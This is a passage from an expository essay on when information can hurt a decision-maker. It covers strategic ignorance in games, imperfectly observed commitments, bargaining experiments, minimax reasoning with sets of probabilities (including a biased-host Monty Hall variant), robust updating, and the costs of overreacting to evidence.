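In each column, looking doubles Ann's payoff. She loses only because Bob switches columns. The same holds if Bob is unsure whether she has looked. Suppose he thinks she has looked with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. Copying her then earns him 1 + q, and naming the other colour earns him 3(1 − q), so he copies her once q exceeds one half. For any given q, looking still doubles Ann's payoff.

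Neyman is right about where the harm comes from, but his result is little help to Ann. If she could look in secret, she would, because looking earns her more in both columns. Bob can work that out, so he will assume that she has looked and copy her, which leaves her with 2. If she hadn't looked, she would get only 1. Secrecy doesn't restore the 3 that she earned when looking was impossible, because she loses money from having the opportunity to look, whether or not anybody sees her take it.

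### Opposed interests and shared ones

None of this can happen to a player who plays optimally in a two-player zero-sum game. Her guarantee is the highest average payoff she can secure whatever her opponent does. Extra information can't lower it, because she can still use every policy she had before by ignoring the information, and her opponent, who hasn't seen it, gains no new policies. In a zero-sum game, her equilibrium payoff equals her guarantee, because if she were getting more, her opponent could switch to a policy that held her to it. He may behave differently once he learns that she is informed, but the guarantee already allows for the worst he can do.

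Looking also raises Ann's guarantee in the guessing game from 1 to 2. Those are her payoffs if Bob always copies her, which is the worst he can do to her. But before she looked, she earned 3, more than her guarantee, because it suited Bob to name the other colour. Once she looks, it suits him to copy her, so she loses that extra and earns only her guarantee of 2.

Extortion disappears in a zero-sum game for a similar reason. If the target's loss of 10 were a gain of 10 for the extortionist, he would inflict the harm, and an offer of 5 would not stop him. Extortion works only when both of them want to avoid the harm.

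The exception applies only to optimal play in games with exactly two players. The guesser who trusts the tampered test too much is worse off for it even when her game is zero-sum. Adding a bystander who pays out everybody's winnings makes the guessing game a three-player zero-sum game, but leaves Ann no better off.

Information is also safe in one sense when players' interests coincide. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) consider games in which a single combination of payoffs is the best available for every player. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium the players could have reached with coarser information is better for any of them. The players may still fail to find the good equilibrium, since there can be others.

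They also prove a converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which no combination is best for everybody, there is a game in which at least one player strictly prefers some equilibrium under coarser information to every equilibrium under finer information. The guessing game is an example, because Ann and Bob each do best by being the only one who is right, and they can't both be. Most real dealings between two parties lie in this middle ground, where the parties disagree about some outcomes and would both like to avoid others.

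### Refusing to look in public

Ann would earn 3 again if she could prove to Bob that she had not looked and could no longer look. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) studies games where players have this option. In its leading example, a government agency wants to buy an internet connection and needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely. Bidders can tell which one it needs from a report it publishes on its operations. A small company can invest in advance in either solution, or not invest and bid high. A large company will not invest and chooses only between a high bid and a low one.

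If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right solution, because that is its best move whatever its rival bids. The large company then does best by bidding low, and each earns 1. The outcome changes if the large company can see that the small one hasn't read the report. If the large company bids high, the small one earns 1.5 on average by investing without knowing which solution is right, and 2 by not investing. If the large company bids low, the small one earns −0.5 on average by investing and 0 by not investing. The small company therefore doesn't invest, the large one does best by bidding high, and each earns 2. The agency hoped for low bids and a tailored solution, and gets neither.

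The small company can prove its ignorance by submitting its bid before the report comes out, or too soon afterwards to have read it. Taneva and Wiseman assume throughout that the other players observe a refusal to look and that nobody can reverse it. Otherwise, the refusal could not influence anyone, and looking would always be at least as good as not looking. They suggest the US Forest Service's timber auctions as a real setting that broadly fits. The Service lets bidders inspect parts of a tract of forest before they bid, but they may choose not to.

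When players can refuse to look at information, its supplier will want them to look, and can either make looking more rewarding or make refusing more painful. Making refusal more painful means giving the other players information that they could use against a refuser. They still have this information when nobody refuses, and it can distort what they do then. Taneva and Wiseman show that, as a result, the option to refuse can leave every player worse off, even if the supplier only wants to maximise the players' payoffs.

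The model also applies to speculators deciding whether to attack a currency and to firms deciding whether to invest. In both cases, economists had worked out the best information to give players, assuming that everyone would look at it. If players can refuse to look, that information no longer leads to an equilibrium in which they all look.

### How clearly must the other side see it?

Refusing to look at evidence is a commitment, and people rarely observe each other's commitments perfectly. Economists have studied how much this matters mainly through a case in which observing a rival's move hurts the observer.

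Two firms sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their combined output, and production costs nothing. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm can instead see the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm will produce 6. The second firm's best response is to produce 3, so the first earns 18 and the second earns 9, less than the 16 it would have earned without seeing its rival's output. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) uses a duopoly to make the point that information can have negative value even when the equilibrium is unique, so the loss does not depend on players settling on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists.

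Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the second firm sees the first firm's choice with a slight chance of error. In his example, each firm chooses between two outputs. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first in each pair.

| | Follower cuts output | Follower keeps normal output |
|---|---|---|
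| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader keeps normal output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more by keeping normal output than by expanding, whatever the follower does. If they choose at the same time, both keep normal output and earn 4 each. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader expands and earns 5, while the follower cuts back and earns 2.

Bagwell found that the slightest error in what the follower observes removes the leader's advantage, as long as neither side randomises. In such an equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so she attributes any contradictory signal to error and disregards it. The leader expects this and has no reason to expand output. Both keep normal output, as they would if the follower could see nothing, and she does better than she would if she observed the leader's move perfectly.

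The result works against someone who wants to protect herself by staying ignorant, because the other side now has to see her commitment. Suppose Bob can tell whether Ann has looked into the box, but is mistaken 1% of the time. If he were certain that she never looks, he would dismiss any sign that she had as a mistake. She could then look and earn 6. So he cannot be certain, and the only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which she looks and earns 2.

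*The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for a follower who can observe the leader's move perfectly but must pay a small cost to do so. In many standard games, the players get the same payoffs as if the follower could not see the move at all. The reason is much the same, since the follower has no reason to pay to observe a move she already expects.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In that equilibrium, when the signal is 99% accurate, the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower cuts output whenever the signal shows an expansion, and about 49% of the time when it shows normal output. The leader's expected payoff is 4.99, compared with 5 under perfect observation. Turocy's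 calculations show that such an equilibrium exists if the signal is at least 75% accurate.

Ann can do the same. If she refuses to look 99% of the time, and Bob copies her about three quarters of the time when he gets a sign that she has looked, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. She earns about 2.98, almost the 3 she would earn if she refused and he could see it perfectly.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended this reply to any number of leaders and followers. Except when payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when observation is slightly noisy. This shows that the equilibrium exists, but not that players would reach it. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) addresses that question by comparing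 several models of how populations of players learn or imitate each other. Only one of the models always leads to the equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value, and in typical cases commitment has no value in the long-run outcome.

People in a laboratory did better than most of those models. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a version of Bagwell's game for money, with a new partner in each round. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with the same 10% error, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11.

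The followers made this possible by believing the signal. Of 212 who received the signal for an expansion, only 16 kept normal output. Each follower who responded was probably right to, because the leader had almost certainly expanded. But as a group they taught the leaders that expanding was profitable. A follower earned 2.40 marks when the leader expanded and she cut back, and 4.80 when both kept normal output. Since partners changed every round, no follower could have built a reputation for ignoring signals.

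The results suggest that a commitment can work even if the other side observes it with slight errors, provided that the other side takes what it sees seriously and has time to learn. But ten rounds with error rates of up to 10% are limited evidence, and the players committed to an action, which is easier to understand than a commitment not to know something.

### Do people refuse harmful information?

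Experimenters have also studied that harder kind of commitment. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025), pairs of participants saw two games, and each person chose, at no cost, whether to learn which one they were playing. In one environment the players' interests coincided in both games, in another they conflicted in both, and in a third there was one game of each type.

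*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports an experiment run at the University of Copenhagen in which the information is the opponent's move. A proposer and a responder each demand part of 100 points. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

A responder who sees the proposer's demand does best by asking for whatever is left, even if that is a single point, so a proposer who expects this can demand 99. If the proposer knows that the responder will not see his demand, he can no longer count on the responder to adjust to it, and any two demands that add up to 100 are an equilibrium. Poulsen and Roos assumed that people would settle on 50 each as the obvious choice. The benefit of refusing to look depends heavily on this assumption, and would be much smaller if custom favoured another division, such as 80 for the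 proposer.

The 254 participants played for 15 rounds, always in the same role but with a partner drawn at random each time. Poulsen and Roos divided them among four versions of the game:

- In the first, the responder decided beforehand whether to see the demand, and the proposer learned of her decision before making it.
- In the second, she also decided beforehand, but the proposer did not learn what she had decided.
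- In the third, she decided after he had made his demand.
- In the fourth, she always saw the demand.

Theory predicts that responders will refuse to look only when the proposer can see the refusal in time.

| Version | Responders who refused | Their earnings after refusing | Their earnings after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Hidden refusal | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
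| Refusal after the demand | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| No refusal possible | – | – | 34.6 |

When the proposer could see that the responder had refused to look at his demand, the split was almost perfectly equal: proposers demanded exactly 50 in 90% of these cases, and responders in 88%. When the proposer saw that the responder would look, he demanded 63 on average. When the refusal was hidden from him, he still demanded about 60. The responder, not knowing this, asked for 49 on average, so the two demands often came to more than 100.

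Responders chose whether to look, so differences between the last two columns may partly reflect differences between people, or between early and late rounds. Comparing whole versions of the game avoids this problem. Averaged over both choices, responders earned about 42 points a round when they could visibly refuse to look, 34.6 when they could not refuse, and about 31 when they could refuse but the refusal was hidden. The option to refuse therefore raised earnings by around 7 points a round when refusal was visible, and may have lowered them slightly when it was hidden.

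Proposers earned only slightly less when the responder visibly refused to look (46.1 points) than when she had to look (48.9). The responders' gain of 11.7 points came mostly from fewer failed bargains. Responders who saw a greedy demand often punished it by asking for more than was left, so that both got nothing. In the version where responders had to look, about 22% did this when the proposer demanded 65, and 70% did it when he demanded 80.

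This willingness to lose money out of indignation probably explains why proposers asked for about 60 rather than 99. This obstinacy, which Schelling recommends, gave responders partial protection even when they had to look. But they lost money by it, because they had to carry out the punishment fairly often. Responders who refused to look were better protected and had nothing to punish.

Most responders needed time to discover this. In the version with visible refusal, fewer than 40% refused to look in the first round, and the share rose by about 3.5 percentage points per round until it passed 85%. By contrast, most people looked from the start when looking was the better choice. Poulsen and Roos found that a responder became more likely to refuse if her earlier refusals had paid well. Some responders still had not learned to refuse by the last round.

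They also found no lasting difference between a hidden refusal and one made after the demand. The two are strategically the same because the proposer cannot react to either. In the early rounds, responders refused more often if they had to decide before the proposer moved, as if deciding first were enough in itself, but this difference faded.

People may learn more slowly in less transparent games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an earlier experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which two firms could each set their output early or wait. Moving early was the better choice whatever the other firm did, but a substantial share of participants still waited, and that share fell only slowly with experience. A responder in the bargaining game only has to notice that looking encourages greedy demands, while a participant in the duopoly must also work out how the two firms' outputs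 determine her profit.

### Ignorance that works as a shield

Refusing information protects a player only if the other side learns of the refusal before it moves and knows she cannot reverse it. This can turn into a race to commit first. There must also be some outcome that both sides want to avoid. When her opponent's gain is exactly her loss, an optimal player does not benefit from giving up information.

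Schelling lists several institutions with these features. Traffic police carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase, so a driver's threats cannot sway an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to him. Some trucks carry signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. Banks put time locks on their vaults. A rule at Yale denied instructors the power to change a course grade once they had recorded it.

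The protection fails if any one of these features is missing. A truck without the sign has the same locks, but a robber will still threaten the driver, who can do nothing to satisfy him. If the bank manager could get around the time lock, a robber would have a reason to threaten her until she did. An officer who hears the motorist's threat before he starts writing is too late, as is a responder who waits until the proposer has made his demand before refusing to look.

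The protection also blocks legitimate actions when nobody is making threats. The time lock keeps out a manager with an honest reason to open the vault, and the rule at Yale prevented an instructor from correcting her own mistake.

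## When is ignoring evidence the best worst-case policy?

Unlike a buyer who misjudges how many tests a seller ran, a decision-maker often has no number in mind at all. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, give the example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city than in others, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would disregard the address. Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible, and they prove that, in one sense, no other policy is better.

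They describe this kind of ignorance by replacing the single probability distribution with the set of all distributions that fit what the decision-maker knows. The doctor's set includes distributions in which tuberculosis is concentrated in the north of the city, others in which it is concentrated in the south, and others in which the address makes no difference. A policy's expected loss depends on the distribution, and the minimax policy is the one whose largest expected loss is smallest. This cautious choice suits someone who suspects that an adversary picks the distribution.

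### Two coin tosses

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe an example by the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, so the two might always match or always differ. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly 1/2.

Suppose the first toss lands heads. The second is certain to be heads if the tosses always match, and tails if they always differ. Any correlation in between is also possible, so the probability that the second toss lands heads spreads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if the first toss lands tails. Statisticians call this dilation. The observer knows beforehand that either result of the first toss will leave her less certain about the second.

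### Worse off for having looked

Dilation may be a reasonable response to an unknown link, but it can lead to bad decisions when combined with caution. Suppose a sealed box holds a red ball with probability 2/3 and a blue one with probability 1/3. The box has a square or round sticker, and the person guessing the ball's colour doesn't know whether the sticker's shape is related to it. She loses 1 if she names the wrong colour and nothing if she names the right one. These numbers come from Grünwald and Halpern's main example.

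If she always guesses red, she loses 1/3 on average, whatever the stickers mean. Suppose instead that she conditions on the sticker before guessing. Square stickers might appear only on boxes with blue balls, or only on boxes with red ones, so after she sees a square, the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1. Either guess could then be certain to be wrong. Her most cautious choice is to toss a coin, which loses 1/2 on average whatever the true probability is. She makes the same choice if she sees a round sticker.

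| Policy | Squares on red balls only, rounds on blue only | Stickers unrelated to colour, half of them square | Squares on blue balls only, rounds on red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red for a square, blue for a round | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The stickers may be unrelated to the colours, and then every policy loses at least 1/3. Always guessing red never loses more than 1/3, so it is a minimax policy.

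A guesser who conditions and then guards against the worst therefore raises her loss from 1/3 to 1/2, even if nobody is trying to deceive her. If 99% of the balls were red, her loss would rise from 1/100 to 1/2. Before she looks, her best plan is to guess red, but she knows she will toss a coin as soon as she sees a sticker of either shape. Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. It cannot happen to someone who has a single probability distribution and updates it by conditioning.

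### Early and late bookies

To explain the inconsistency, Grünwald and Halpern imagine that the guesser plays against a bookie who gains whatever she loses. They describe two games, which differ only in when the bookie chooses the link between stickers and colours. The game against an early bookie goes like this:

1. The bookie chooses a rule linking stickers to colours, under which 2/3 of all balls are red.
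2. Chance picks a sticker according to that rule, and both players see it.
3. The guesser names a colour.
4. Chance draws the ball, with the probabilities that the rule gives for that sticker.

A late bookie chooses his rule only after chance has picked the sticker and both players have seen it. The guesser names a colour, and chance draws the ball as before.

The early bookie has to use one rule for both stickers. Suppose half the stickers are square, and he makes blue 2/3 likely in the square boxes. That uses up all the blue balls he is allowed, so every round box must hold a red one. A guesser who always says red loses 2/3 on average after a square and nothing after a round, so the overall average loss is still 1/3.

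The late bookie can get around this constraint. If a square comes up, he chooses the rule that puts squares only on blue balls, and if a round comes up, he chooses the rule that puts rounds only on blue balls. Under each rule 2/3 of the balls are red overall, but he uses each rule only when it produces a blue ball. A guesser who always says red therefore loses every time, and her best policy is to toss a coin.

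Grünwald and Halpern prove that this holds in general. In equilibrium, an agent who faces an early bookie follows a policy that is minimax before she looks, while one who faces a late bookie follows a policy that is minimax after conditioning. They conclude that the two policies are not really inconsistent, because each is right for its own game, both before and after the observation. They also note that the late bookie learns from the observation too, and may benefit from it more than the agent does.

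A gambler who bribes a tipster before the season starts is like the early bookie, whereas one who waits for the published tip before deciding whether to dope the horse is like the late bookie. Most people who are unsure how evidence relates to an outcome face no bookie, but the early one is usually the better model for them, because looking at the evidence doesn't change the outcome, just as a doctor who looks up a patient's address doesn't change the patient's disease.

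Conditioning can also discard information the sticker gives about the early bookie's choice. In a case adapted from Grünwald and Halpern, he can choose between only two rules. Under rule A, 90% of stickers are square, and the ball is red in 90% of the boxes with square stickers and 10% of those with round ones. Under rule B, 90% of stickers are round, and the ball is red in 90% of the boxes with round stickers and 10% of those with square ones. Under either rule, 82% of the balls are red.

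After seeing a square, someone who conditions each rule separately gets two probabilities for red, 0.9 and 0.1. She treats them equally, so she tosses a coin and loses 1/2 on average. But squares are nine times as common under rule A, so the square is good evidence that the bookie chose A. If she had ignored the sticker and said red, she would have lost only 0.18 on average.

### When is ignoring enough?

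Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation is minimax if the decision-maker cannot rule out that it is irrelevant. Specifically, for any overall outcome probabilities she considers possible, her set of distributions must contain one with those probabilities in which the observation and the outcome are independent. As with the stickers, no use of an observation that may be irrelevant can improve her worst case.

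The theorem covers the tampered test, whose results carry no information when the adversary falsifies a share t = 3/8 of them. A guesser who thinks t could be anything from 0 to 1 therefore cannot do better in the worst case than by ignoring the results. If she is sure that t is at most 0.3, she should trust them, because she then earns at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 for ignoring them.

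*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007), an earlier version of the work, described the theorem as showing exactly when ignoring evidence is optimal. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, as the 2011 version acknowledges. For example, suppose 2/3 of the balls are red and a test of a ball's color is right exactly 60% of the time. After a blue result, the probability of red is still 4/7, so the best guess is red whatever the result, and the guesser loses nothing by ignoring the test even though it is informative.

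They also give a sufficient condition for conditioning to be minimax, called rectangularity, which they take from the economists Epstein and Schneider. In the sticker example, a set would be rectangular if the bookie could independently choose how often each sticker appears, the probability of red in square boxes and the probability of red in round ones. He can't, because 2/3 of all balls must be red, so he has to make up for blue balls in one kind of box with red balls in the other.

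Suppose instead that half the stickers are square, and that the guesser knows only that the probability of red is between 0.6 and 0.8 in boxes with square stickers and between 0.1 and 0.3 in boxes with round ones. The two probabilities can take any combination of values in these ranges. If she conditions on the sticker, she says red for a square and blue for a round, and loses at most (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35. If she ignores the stickers, she cannot guarantee a loss below 0.5. A bookie in this game gains nothing by waiting to see the sticker, because he can already choose the worst probability for each shape.

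Whether ignoring evidence is the best policy also depends on how much the decision-maker loses when she is wrong. Suppose red and blue are equally likely, a report names one of the colours, and she loses 1 for a wrong guess if the report is true and 2 if it is false. If she ignores the report, she may lose 1 on average, since the report might be false every time she guesses wrong. Grünwald and Halpern show that she does better to name the reported colour with probability 1/3 and the other colour with probability 2/3. If the report is true, she loses 1 with probability 2/3, and if it is false, she loses 2 with probability 1/3, so her expected loss is 2/3 in either case. An adversary who sees the observation before he sets the stakes can create this kind of problem.

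### Can she learn the link?

Someone who ignores an observation can at least predict how well she will do. If she is right that 2/3 of the balls are red, her average loss will be 1/3, as she expects. Someone who relies on a mistaken link between the observation and the ball's color may do much worse than she expects. But a person who has seen past cases can often learn what the link is.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* also considers a predictor who initially treats all possible links between the observation and the outcome as equally likely. Before she has any data, she predicts as if she were ignoring the observation, because links in opposite directions cancel out. After a single past case, she starts to use the observation. In one example, she has four past cases, the two outcomes are equally likely, and one kind of error is penalized 1.4 times as heavily as the other.

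If the observation is irrelevant, chance patterns in those four cases mislead her, and her average loss is more than a tenth higher than if she had ignored it. If the observation reveals the outcome perfectly, four cases are enough for her to be right every time, while ignoring it would give her an average loss of 0.5. Ignoring the observation therefore avoids a small extra loss but risks a large one. Grünwald and Halpern suggest that minimax regret may suit some situations better. Regret is how much more someone loses than she would have with the best choice for the true distribution. By that measure, learning from past cases does at least as well as ignoring the observation in this example. Past cases are less useful against an adversary who can change the link between observation and outcome after she has learned it.

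### Using part of an observation

A decision-maker can also sort the possible observations into groups and condition only on the group that contains her observation. Grünwald and Halpern call this form of coarsening C-conditioning, where C is the set of groups. It is the same as ordinary conditioning if every observation has its own group, and the same as ignoring the observation if there is only one group.

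Suppose red and blue are equally likely, and a laboratory report gives the result of the 80% test together with a comment. The guesser doesn't know how the comment relates to the colour of the ball. If she conditions on both the result and the comment, the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1, so she tosses a coin and has an expected loss of 1/2. If she ignores the whole report, her expected loss is also 1/2. If she uses the test result but ignores the comment, it is 0.2. No policy has a better worst case, because the comment may be meaningless.

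Coarsening can also keep her calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she says 30%, and likewise for every other figure she uses. Grünwald and Halpern extend the idea to someone who reports a set of probabilities. If she is calibrated, each set she reports contains exactly the probabilities that the outcome could have across the occasions when she reports it.

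A guesser who conditions on the square and round stickers fails this test. She reports "anywhere from 0 to 1" for every box, but the probability of red across all boxes must be 2/3. If she ignores the stickers, she reports 2/3 and is calibrated.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose the stickers always identify the colour, but nobody knows what share of the balls are red. Someone who ignores the stickers and reports that the probability of red is "anywhere from 0 to 1" is calibrated, even though she could have used the stickers to name the colour of every ball. Grünwald and Halpern therefore define a stricter standard, sharp calibration, under which no other calibrated method may report narrower sets of probabilities.

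Their main result on calibration applies to convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members. For such a set, some way of grouping the observations is always sharply calibrated, and every sharply calibrated method amounts to conditioning on groups. If the set is also rectangular, ordinary conditioning is sharply calibrated. In the 2007 version they made their claim for all sets, and they rewrote this part in the 2011 version to correct an error.

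### Monty Hall with a biased host

Sometimes no grouping gives the best policy. Grünwald and Halpern show this with a variant of the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat, then lets her switch to the remaining door.

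If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others. Suppose he then opens door 3 with probability q, which the contestant does not know. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. The probability that he opens door 3 is therefore q/3 + 1/3, and the probability that the car is behind door 1, given that he did, is

(q/3)/(q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

This is 1/3 if he chooses at random, 0 if he avoids door 3 whenever he can, and 1/2 if he opens it whenever he can. After he opens door 2, the probability for door 1 is (1 − q)/(2 − q), which also lies between 0 and 1/2. But the contestant can evaluate a policy of always switching without knowing q, because she wins whenever her first choice was wrong, which happens 2/3 of the time.

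In the original puzzle, conditioning leads to the same policy. Door 1 has a probability of at most 1/2 of hiding the car, so switching wins at least half the time, while sticking might never win. The 2007 version wrongly assumed that a contestant who conditioned would choose between the two doors at random. The 2011 version repairs the example by adding a small penalty for switching to a goat. For example, she loses 1 if she sticks and gets a goat, but 1.1 if she switches and gets one.

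She can group the host's two possible moves together or keep them separate. If she groups them, she ignores which door he opened. All three doors look equally good, so she sticks with door 1 to avoid the extra cost. If she keeps them separate, she conditions on the opened door and guards against the worst case, so she switches with probability 1/2.1, or about 0.48.

| Policy | Chance of winning the car | Expected loss |
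|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Condition on the opened door, then guard against the worst | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Ignore which door he opened, and stick | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These figures are the same for every q. A contestant who conditions does badly because she guards against two different hosts. When door 3 opens, she fears a host who favours door 3, and when door 2 opens, she fears one who favours door 2. No host can favour both doors, and a contestant who chooses her policy in advance takes advantage of that.

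### Probabilities that hold up under any protocol

The host's choice matters because his possible reports overlap. When he opens door 3, he reports that the car is behind door 1 or 2, and when he opens door 2, he reports that it is behind door 1 or 3, so both reports include door 1. Coarsening at random, the condition for taking a report at face value, therefore fails. When the car is behind door 1, it would require the host always to open door 3 and also always to open door 2, which is impossible.

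In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only if the possible reports never overlap. When they overlap, it can still hold in special cases. For example, suppose each of several instruments sorts the states into non-overlapping groups and reports the group that contains the true state. If someone picks an instrument without regard to the state, the reader can condition on its report in the ordinary way. The condition fails if an adversary picks the instrument after learning the state.

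A person who cannot assume coarsening at random could keep a set of distributions, at the risk of dilation. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to get a single distribution instead, by treating updating as a game. A quizmaster sees the outcome and sends a contestant a true message about it. The contestant knows the prior probability of each outcome but not how the quizmaster chooses his messages. She states a probability for each outcome and suffers a loss that depends on how well she predicted. The quizmaster tries to make that loss as large as possible.

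In their example, someone rolls a fair die and can report only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or in {3, 4, 5, 6}. A 1 or a 2 always produces the first report, while a 3 or a 4 might produce either. After hearing the first report, the best worst-case answer is therefore a probability of 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. Most people would instead give each of the four numbers 1/4.

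They measure the loss as minus the logarithm of the probability that the contestant gave to the true outcome. In bits (base-2 logarithms), the average losses are as follows.

| Method | Probabilities after the report {1, 2, 3, 4} | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Robust updating | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.92 |
| Conditioning on the content | 1/4 each | 2.00 |
| Ignoring the report | 1/6 for each of the six numbers | 2.58 |

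The reporter's choice of report doesn't affect any of these losses, because robust updating gives a 3 a probability of 1/6 after either report. Van Ommen and colleagues call this property reverse coarsening at random. It requires each outcome to have the same updated probability under every message the reporter could send when it occurs. No method has a lower worst-case loss, because these probabilities are correct if the reporter tosses a coin to choose his report whenever he rolls a 3 or a 4.

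A contestant who knew the protocol could sometimes do better. If the reporter always said {1, 2, 3, 4} when he rolled a 3 or a 4, she would lose only 1.67 bits on average. Not knowing the protocol adds a quarter of a bit to her average loss, and ignoring the report would add another two thirds of a bit.

For Monty Hall, robust updating gives the familiar probabilities of 1/3 for the door first chosen and 2/3 for the other unopened door. These probabilities are optimal for a wide range of loss functions. The same is true of the robust probabilities in any game where each message leaves exactly two outcomes open and the loss function treats the outcomes alike. In some other games, the best worst-case probabilities depend on the loss function. This is a drawback, because one attraction of probabilities is that a person can form them before deciding what to use them for.

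Van Ommen and colleagues admit that few senders try to be as uninformative as possible. A company may want to look good, and a newspaper may want to sell copies. They defend the worst-case approach as a guarantee for people who do not know how a message came about and do not want to guess.

### Paying not to know

A cautious person who expects her beliefs to dilate may even pay to avoid evidence. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) raised this problem, and Bradley and Steele (2016) illustrate it in *Can free evidence be bad?* with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

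The probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Suppose the bettor can learn for free which urn the coin picked. Whichever urn it was, the probability of black could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. A bettor who guards against the worst case would decline the bet and get 0. She foresees this, so she is willing to pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

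She predicts her own later decisions and takes them into account when choosing now, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. She would prefer to hear the answer and bet anyway, but she knows that she won't bet once she has heard it. Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how paying to avoid the answer could be worthwhile, because a sensible person would ignore an unhelpful answer. But a bettor who always guards against the worst case after conditioning on the answer can't ignore it. Good's theorem doesn't rule out her behaviour, since it assumes a single probability distribution.

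Seidenfeld takes such cases as evidence against choosing by the worst case after conditioning. Grünwald and Halpern agree that this method is inferior, but they defend choosing the whole policy in advance by its worst case. By Savage's argument, hearing the answer then cannot make her best worst case any worse, so she has no reason to pay to avoid it. But she must keep to the policy after hearing the answer, even if another choice then looks safer. An updateless agent would, because it follows the policy that looked best beforehand without reconsidering.

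Bradley and Steele keep sophisticated choice and change the decision rule instead. Their preferred rule permits an option unless another has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Once the bettor knows the urn, the rule permits both betting and declining, because each has the higher expected payoff under some distributions. They prove that the rule never requires paying to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits it. They consider this acceptable, and note that earlier results show no rule for imprecise beliefs can do better.

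Their rule answers the objection that imprecise beliefs force people to pay to remain ignorant, but it offers limited protection against an adversary. After seeing a square sticker, the guesser may either keep guessing red or toss a coin. If she tosses the coin, she loses 1/2 instead of 1/3. An adversary who knows that she will do this can harm her without any information about the ball, by putting a sticker on the box and leaving her unsure what it means.

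## Does changing one's mind by less than Bayes' rule says give protection?

Someone who distrusts an observation can also move her probabilities only part of the way to where Bayes' rule would put them. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, test this policy against an adversary who cannot alter the evidence but decides which bets she may make after seeing it. She can lose any amount to him if she moves her probabilities further than Bayes' rule says, but she cannot lose anything if she moves them less far.

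In the game, a decision-maker and an adversary both know the prior and how reliable the evidence is. Only the decision-maker sees the observation, and she updates her probabilities, perhaps incorrectly. The adversary knows how she updates but not what she saw. He offers her a menu of bets, from which she may take one or none, aiming to minimize her average winnings.

In the sealed-box example, red and blue are equally likely and the test is right 70% of the time. The correct probability of red is 0.7 after a red result and 0.3 after a blue one. The decision-maker underreacts if her own probability lies between the prior and the correct value, and overreacts if it moves from the prior past the correct value. After a red result, 0.6 is an underreaction and 0.9 is an overreaction.

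### Too far and not far enough

Suppose she moves to 0.9 after a red result and 0.1 after a blue one. The adversary offers a bet that wins her 1 if the ball is red and loses her 4 if it is blue, which is worth taking only if the probability of red is above 0.8. After a red result she accepts, expecting to gain 0.5, but the bet's actual expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. After a blue result she declines. Each result comes up half the time, so she loses 0.25 on average. If he multiplies both stakes by a thousand, she still accepts after a red result, and her average loss rises to 250.

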